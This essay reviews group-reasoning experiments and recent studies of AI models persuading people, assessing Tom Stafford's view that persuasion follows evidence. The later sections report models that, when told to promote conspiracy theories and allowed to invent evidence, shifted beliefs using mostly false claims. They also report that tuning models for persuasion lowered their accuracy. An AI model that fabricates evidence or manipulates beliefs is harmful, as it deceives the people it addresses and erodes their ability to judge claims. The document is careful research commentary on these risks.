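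Trouche and colleagues replied with experiments that removed the signs of confidence. They gave 42 students in Paris problems such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct one is 5. Each student then read a printed argument from an earlier participant. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. Nobody abandoned a right answer in 35 opportunities to do so.

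In a second problem, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that there is no way to tell without knowing whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave that answer, 39% switched after reading one argument, and those who had been surest were no less likely to switch. When the researchers altered the question so that the same argument no longer worked, only one of 26 people was persuaded by it.

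When students in Neuchâtel discussed the Linda problem in groups, all 11 groups in which someone started with the right answer settled on it, although in four of them that person was not the most confident member. Trouche and colleagues had excluded one other group, which dropped the right answer after pointing out that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.

This is a good reply for problems of this kind. Trouche and colleagues chose problems that hardly anyone gets right without understanding the answer, and they counted people as correct only if they could justify their answer. They accept that confidence also influences groups. Their experiments show that people can judge an argument on its content, but not how often they do so when the content is harder to check.

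The claim about evolution is harder to test. In a 2018 interview with ProSocial World, Mercier and Sperber argue that if reasoning were for improving one's own knowledge, its bias towards one's own side would make no sense. This is a fair challenge to the older view, but reasoning could also have evolved to help groups find the truth together, with persuasion as a means to that end. The experiments on groups fit this explanation equally well. Stafford doesn't need to settle how reasoning evolved, because his case depends on how people reason now. In a Times Higher Education review of Mercier and Sperber's *The Enigma of Reason*, he called homages to human irrationality "scientifically sterile" and "socially corrosive".

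### Beyond puzzles

Groups also do well on some questions where no member can prove the answer. In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Stafford discusses experiments by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues in which people estimated quantities that few of them were likely to know. Averaging separate guesses helps, but groups did better still when they agreed on how to work out the answer. A member who can't prove the right number may still be able to show that one method is better than another.

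Political questions often have no agreed method for settling them. Stafford's evidence here comes from deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers recruit a sample of the public, give them balanced information, let them discuss an issue and question experts, and then ask for their opinions. Stafford reports that participants typically end up better informed, more willing to compromise and less extreme in their views, for instance less favourable to prison as a way of dealing with crime. This is evidence that ordinary people can discuss politics sensibly. But participants also get briefing papers and access to experts, so the change in opinion can't be attributed to the discussion alone. More moderate opinions also aren't necessarily more accurate.

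The psychologist Jonathan Haidt raises a more basic difficulty in *The Righteous Mind*. He argues that intuitions come before reasons in moral disputes, and that persuading anyone is next to impossible when groups are competing, as they are in American politics. Stafford answers that useful discussion requires mutual respect. Moshman reached a similar view in a later review of research on group reasoning, stressing respect for both reasons and persons. This requirement explains why evidence from cooperative groups and evidence from partisan quarrels can support different conclusions. With this answer, Stafford also concedes much of Haidt's point, because political enemies usually lack such respect and he does not show that argument can create it.

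In later work with Christine De Kock and Andreas Vlachos, Stafford examined 213 disagreements between Wikipedia editors, half of which had escalated. They ranked the messages on a scale from name-calling up to refuting the central point. Stafford's slides report that the level of argument correlated only weakly with whether the editors resolved the dispute, even though they were supposedly working on a shared project. Editors used plenty of high-level arguments whether or not the dispute escalated. Those who avoided escalation made more cooperative moves, a category that included asking questions, conceding points and suggesting compromises.

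### DeliData

Stafford has since run much larger tests of group discussion with Vlachos and Georgi Karadzhov, computer scientists at Cambridge. To build the DeliData dataset, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) recorded 500 online groups of two to five people discussing the Wason task. Each person answered alone, chatted with the group for a few minutes and then answered again. Nearly all were strangers recruited through a website for paid odd jobs. They received $2, plus $1 for the right answer.

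Members' average score rose in 64% of the groups. Each person earned a quarter of a point for every card they correctly chose or left alone, so choosing E and 6 earned 0.5 and choosing E alone earned 0.75. A group could therefore improve without anyone solving the task. The proportion of fully correct answers rose from 11% to 33%, a large gain but far below Moshman and Geil's 75%. In the 18 groups of volunteers from a university psychology department, it rose from 19% to 57%. The researchers suspect that these volunteers were more dedicated, which fits Stafford's view that commitment to the task matters.

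Among these strangers, members who started with the right answer often failed to convince anyone, but other groups made up the difference by discovering the answer during discussion. When exactly one member had started with the right answer, that person convinced somebody else in only 35% of discussions. In 44% of the groups where at least one person finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it. Overall, 33% of people finished with the right answer. That is close to the share expected if solvers always convinced their groups, since with an 11% success rate and about three people per group, roughly 31% of groups should include a solver.

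Some people may have improved just by having a second try, since the researchers had no comparison group that reconsidered the task alone. This probably explains little of the gain, because in pilot work for the Linda problem only about 5% of people changed their answers while writing out a justification. The researchers also removed 160 conversations that were too short or poor, or had too few active members, so the results describe groups that had a substantial discussion.

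### Does disagreement help?

Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, used DeliData to study which groups improved most. Groups whose members began with more varied answers improved more, whether or not one of those answers was correct. Larger groups also improved more, but size made no further difference once the researchers accounted for the number of different answers. Groups discussed more possible solutions when members asked each other for reasons. The study was observational, and the researchers suspect that varied ideas and good discussion produce each other.

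The results for chess are less encouraging. In *DeliChess*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026), again including Stafford, asked groups of chess players to choose among five possible moves and used a chess program to rank the choices. Across 321 discussions, the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.55 on a scale where the best move earns 1. Scores went up in 157 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and went down in 114. A minority's best move became the group's most common choice in 52 discussions, but in 60, somebody began with the best move and the group ended up favouring another.

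A chess player who has found the best move often can't prove it in a short chat, because the proof may depend on many possible replies. On Laughlin and Ellis's account, "truth wins" should therefore be weaker in chess, and it was. The chess results also complicate the finding about diversity. Groups gained more when some members had played much better than others at the start, but whether members had chosen different moves made no difference. This suggests that groups benefit from having someone worth learning from, rather than from disagreement itself. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a paper on debates between AI models, reports larger gains when the models' first answers differ.

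### Chatbots that help groups deliberate

Karadzhov also built a chatbot, DeliBot, to improve group discussions. It asks questions, such as why someone chose a particular card, and leaves the group to find the answer, whereas a chatbot designed for one-to-one persuasion supplies arguments. Cambridge Language Sciences' *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports that groups with the bot did slightly but significantly better on the Wason task than groups without it.

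DeliBot's benefit did not clearly carry over to a new task. In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave 49 people three-paragraph news articles and asked which paragraph an AI model had written. People answered alone and then in groups of two or three, half of which used a version of DeliBot. Groups with the bot talked more, asked each other for reasons more often and reached agreement on 95% of articles, compared with 85% for groups without it. But accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both conditions, from 49% to 57% with the bot and from 46% to 55% without it. With only ten groups in each condition, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the bot.

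In the less successful groups, the bot often spoke after people had agreed or moved on. Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos had already found timing difficult in *What makes you change your mind?* (2022), where they tried to detect the message that makes someone change their answer. Stafford describes this task as hard but not impossible.

Choosing what to say is also difficult. Zhu and colleagues showed three recent AI models 60 unfinished chess discussions and asked what kind of contribution should come next, such as a request for reasons or a new alternative. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, matched a helpful human contribution 35% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A different contribution might sometimes have helped just as much, so this test probably underestimates how useful the models could be.

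## Do experiments with persuasive AI support the book?

Researchers who study human persuaders have to recruit, train and pay them. A chatbot can argue with thousands of people and follow different instructions with each, so experiments with AI have tested Stafford's thesis on a larger scale than the studies available to him in 2015.

In an early study, published in 2022, Stafford and Charlotte Brand found that vaccine-hesitant people in the UK had more positive attitudes after reading prepared dialogues that answered common concerns about Covid-19 vaccines. Two years later, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories to describe one they believed and their reasons for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI, then argued against the theory, responding to those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower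 two months later. Conspiracy believers are supposed to be among the hardest people to persuade with evidence, so this was a striking result in Stafford's favour.

### The studies of December 2025

Two larger studies came out on the same day in December 2025, one in Science and one in Nature. In the Science study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, people rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. The models moved people's final ratings by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after some of the conversations, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

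The researchers also randomly assigned each model a strategy. Some strategies came from the psychology of persuasion, such as storytelling, moral reframing (fitting the argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's own experiences). Another told the model to provide facts and evidence. The factual strategy worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction. Tailoring the conversation to information about the person added only 0.4 points.

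Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, and each additional claim corresponded to about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion. They did not set the number of claims directly, so other things that changed with it may explain some of this association.

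In the Nature study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in the United States (about 2,300 participants), Canada (about 1,500) and Poland (about 2,100). A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a chatbot supporting Trump had a smaller effect on Harris supporters. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. The chatbots relied mostly on politeness and evidence, and became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

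### Stafford's reading

Stafford welcomed both studies in his newsletter the following week. In *Language models are persuasive*, he argues that they are good news for human rationality because the models persuaded people as anyone else would, by citing evidence and making arguments, and used no "Words of Power" to unlock people's minds. The "grab-bag of persuasive tricks" from psychology mattered less.

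This is better evidence against Robert Cialdini's list of influences than the book had, because Hackenburg and colleagues directly compared facts with psychological techniques. But their strategies overlapped little with Cialdini's. One was to tell people that others agreed, which is his principle of social proof, but none involved doing the listener a favour or invoking scarcity.

Stafford also plays down the danger. He doubts that the effects last or lead to action, and expects people to hear the other side as well. He thinks any disruption will come from the scale at which models can hold conversations, since they show nothing like "superhuman" persuasion. He writes that the models did not clearly outperform a fixed written message. An earlier study by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, supports him on that point, finding that neither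 tailoring nor interaction clearly improved on a generic message. But the Science study he was discussing found that conversations with one model were 41% more persuasive than a written message, and conversations with another were 52% more persuasive.

He thinks the main safeguard is that people can withdraw their trust. People in these experiments gave the models the benefit of the doubt, but he expects people to stop doing so if models start spreading lies. He compares models to books, which have been able to contain lies for centuries. He thinks persuasion that goes against the facts may work for a time, but whoever makes the case that best fits the truth will have the advantage.

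### Facts do not help every model

The advantage of factual prompts has not held up across models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information prompt on newer models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans, who discussed the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. Overall, the prompt did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. It appeared to help Claude and Grok, although the gains were small relative to their margins of error, and it made OpenAI's models less persuasive. GPT-5 increased the share of people taking its side by 20 percentage points with the plain prompt and by 11 with the information prompt. The information prompt also reduced GPT-4.1's effect in the first experiment, but by less.

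Chen and colleagues also had an LLM rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations. Citing named sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people were persuaded. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association, and rebutting the other person's view was associated with less persuasion. These ratings can't show causation, because a model may suggest a petition only to someone who is already being persuaded. But they do count against Stafford's statement that evidence and argument are "the crucial ingredient". Chen and colleagues also question the Nature study's strongest support for that statement, because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation generally.

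None of this supports the old view that people won't change their minds about politics. In the same experiments, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a short video of a human advocate.

### Accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an LLM with web search to check 466,769 claims from their conversations. The LLM rated 81% of the claims accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers estimated that a model set up for maximum persuasion would move people 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

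David Rand, who worked on both studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth. His explanation was that a model that needs many facts eventually runs out of good ones. Stafford similarly notes that inaccuracy did not itself increase persuasion and that telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. He compares the models' indifference to truth with the philosophical definition of bullshit.

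However, the fabrication test was weak. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so we can infer little from it about a model that lies freely. Even if false claims persuade no better than true ones, that isn't enough to support Stafford's optimism. If people can recognise good evidence, false claims should persuade them less, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of that.

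### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

Having the same LLM argue both sides directly tests whether truth has an advantage. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

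The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training. It lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points out of 100 when arguing against it and raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for it, a difference small enough to be chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results. People also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than those against it.

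Some of the findings fit Stafford's argument better. Arguments against a conspiracy theory were more likely to change someone's mind completely, with 16% of those who heard them moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. When the researchers corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory made them far less willing to share posts supporting it, while the case for it had little effect on what they would share. People may be more careful with claims when their own reputation is at stake.

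GPT-4o was clearly better at lowering average belief in conspiracies than at raising it only when the researchers restricted the model. When they told it to use accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. It failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against the theory instead. It could still mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

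The researchers gave four of the most advanced models available at the time permission to invent evidence, and the results varied widely. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies and lowered belief by 14 points even when instructed to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised it by between 16 and 23 points. The researchers checked the claims the models made when arguing for a conspiracy and found that 89% of Gemini's and 82% of Grok's were false. Stafford wrote that persuaders have to work with the grain of reality, but these two models persuaded people, at least for the length of the experiment, while making mostly false claims.

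### Will people stop trusting models that lie?

Stafford could reply that one conversation is too short for people to learn which models are unreliable. The experiments don't refute this, but they show how hard the learning would be. In the first conspiracy experiment, trust in AI rose after the conversation whichever side the model took, and rose slightly more among people who had heard the case for the conspiracy. The participants didn't yet know that the model had misled them. People can only withdraw trust from a model that lies if they find out, and usually a journalist, a fact-checker or a rival has to tell them. Stafford does list fact-checkers and the media among the institutions that keep persuasion tied to reality, and the success of the corrections suggests that fact-checking can work when people see it.

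People may also lose trust in a model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to be truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Some first read a warning that the model was biased against their party, with details of donations and remarks by OpenAI's chief executive. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without a warning and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more.

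This supports Stafford's view that a model's persuasiveness depends on trust, but it is a problem for his prediction that people will trust models that are accurate. A message about the model's politics made it less effective at correcting people's errors, and a partisan could use the same tactic to make supporters distrust a reliable model. Still, nearly three-quarters of the effect remained. That is more encouraging than Stafford's vaccine essay, in which he thought no amount of information from a distrusted source would win over committed opponents. However, a short warning creates much milder distrust than years of suspicion.

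### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) soon put Stafford's claim that models are not superhuman persuaders to a harder test. It compared leading models with several groups of people, including elite debaters and canvassers, across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

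| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who returned and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They then made more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

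The researchers also held the AI to roughly the length and speed of human replies. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI's average number of factual claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Stafford's 2025 statement is therefore out of date for text conversations between strangers. No individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. His explanation of how models persuade holds up much better, since the AI's advantage over the best humans seems to come from how much it can say in the time available. But even the slowed version matched coached champions, so it was still much more persuasive than ordinary people. Hackenburg and colleagues limited length and speed together,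 so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

The experiments partly supported Stafford's doubts about whether persuasion leads to action and whether it lasts. In a separate experiment, people who had talked to the AI gave an average of 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had talked to professional canvassers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But the chatbots' effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour, so evidence that facts change opinions may not explain what gets people to act. The effects faded, as Stafford had expected. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders'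 effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

Stafford maintained his interpretation in a 2026 commentary on these experiments, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*. He again calls fact-based persuasion good news. Because persuasion requires evidence, he argues, what people can be persuaded of ultimately depends on "what can reasonably be claimed about reality". He adds that people can choose whether to open themselves to persuasion, and that 14 minutes of sincere engagement may be much more than most normally give an opposing view. He is right about attention, but the conspiracy experiments count heavily against his claim about reality, because people responded to claims that merely looked like evidence.

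### Is this responding to reason?

Whether the results are good news for reason depends on why making more claims is more persuasive. The researchers who tested expert persuaders list three possibilities that their data cannot separate. Each claim may add a little weight to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. In both cases, people are responding to reasons. The third possibility is that listeners treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. A long list would then work much like the Princeton professor's name in the exam experiments, as a cue that lets people avoid thinking about the argument.

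In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o made about 12 substantive claims per conversation whether or not the researchers told it to be truthful. But even when the truthful version did argue for a conspiracy, it had only 64% of the ordinary version's effect, so people were evidently responding to the content of the claims as well as their number. True evidence for a false theory tends to be weaker than invented evidence, and it persuaded them less. People could tell to some extent how strongly a claim would support the conclusion if it were true, but they were apparently much worse at telling whether it was true.

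In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People's suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. The Nijmegen students similarly overlooked the flaws planted in arguments for an exam. Trouche and colleagues' participants almost always rejected a faulty argument about a logic problem, but they had everything they needed to check it, which is usually not true of someone hearing a statistic about immigration.

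It would be harsh to call them irrational for that. Nobody can look up 37 claims during a 14-minute chat, and it is reasonable to give some weight to specific facts from a source that is usually right. A shift of ten points out of 100 is also small. But the chatbots were told to persuade, so they gave people information about only one position, and even a truthful advocate leaves out facts that help the other side. This matters because, as Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary published alongside the Science study, the ideal of the better argument winning only works if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

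Most of the conversations still count as rational persuasion in Stafford's sense, because people changed their views in response to what they took to be evidence. He also claims that such persuasion will stay tied to reality, but that depends on somebody checking the evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues think this job will fall more to the people who build and deploy the models than to audiences.
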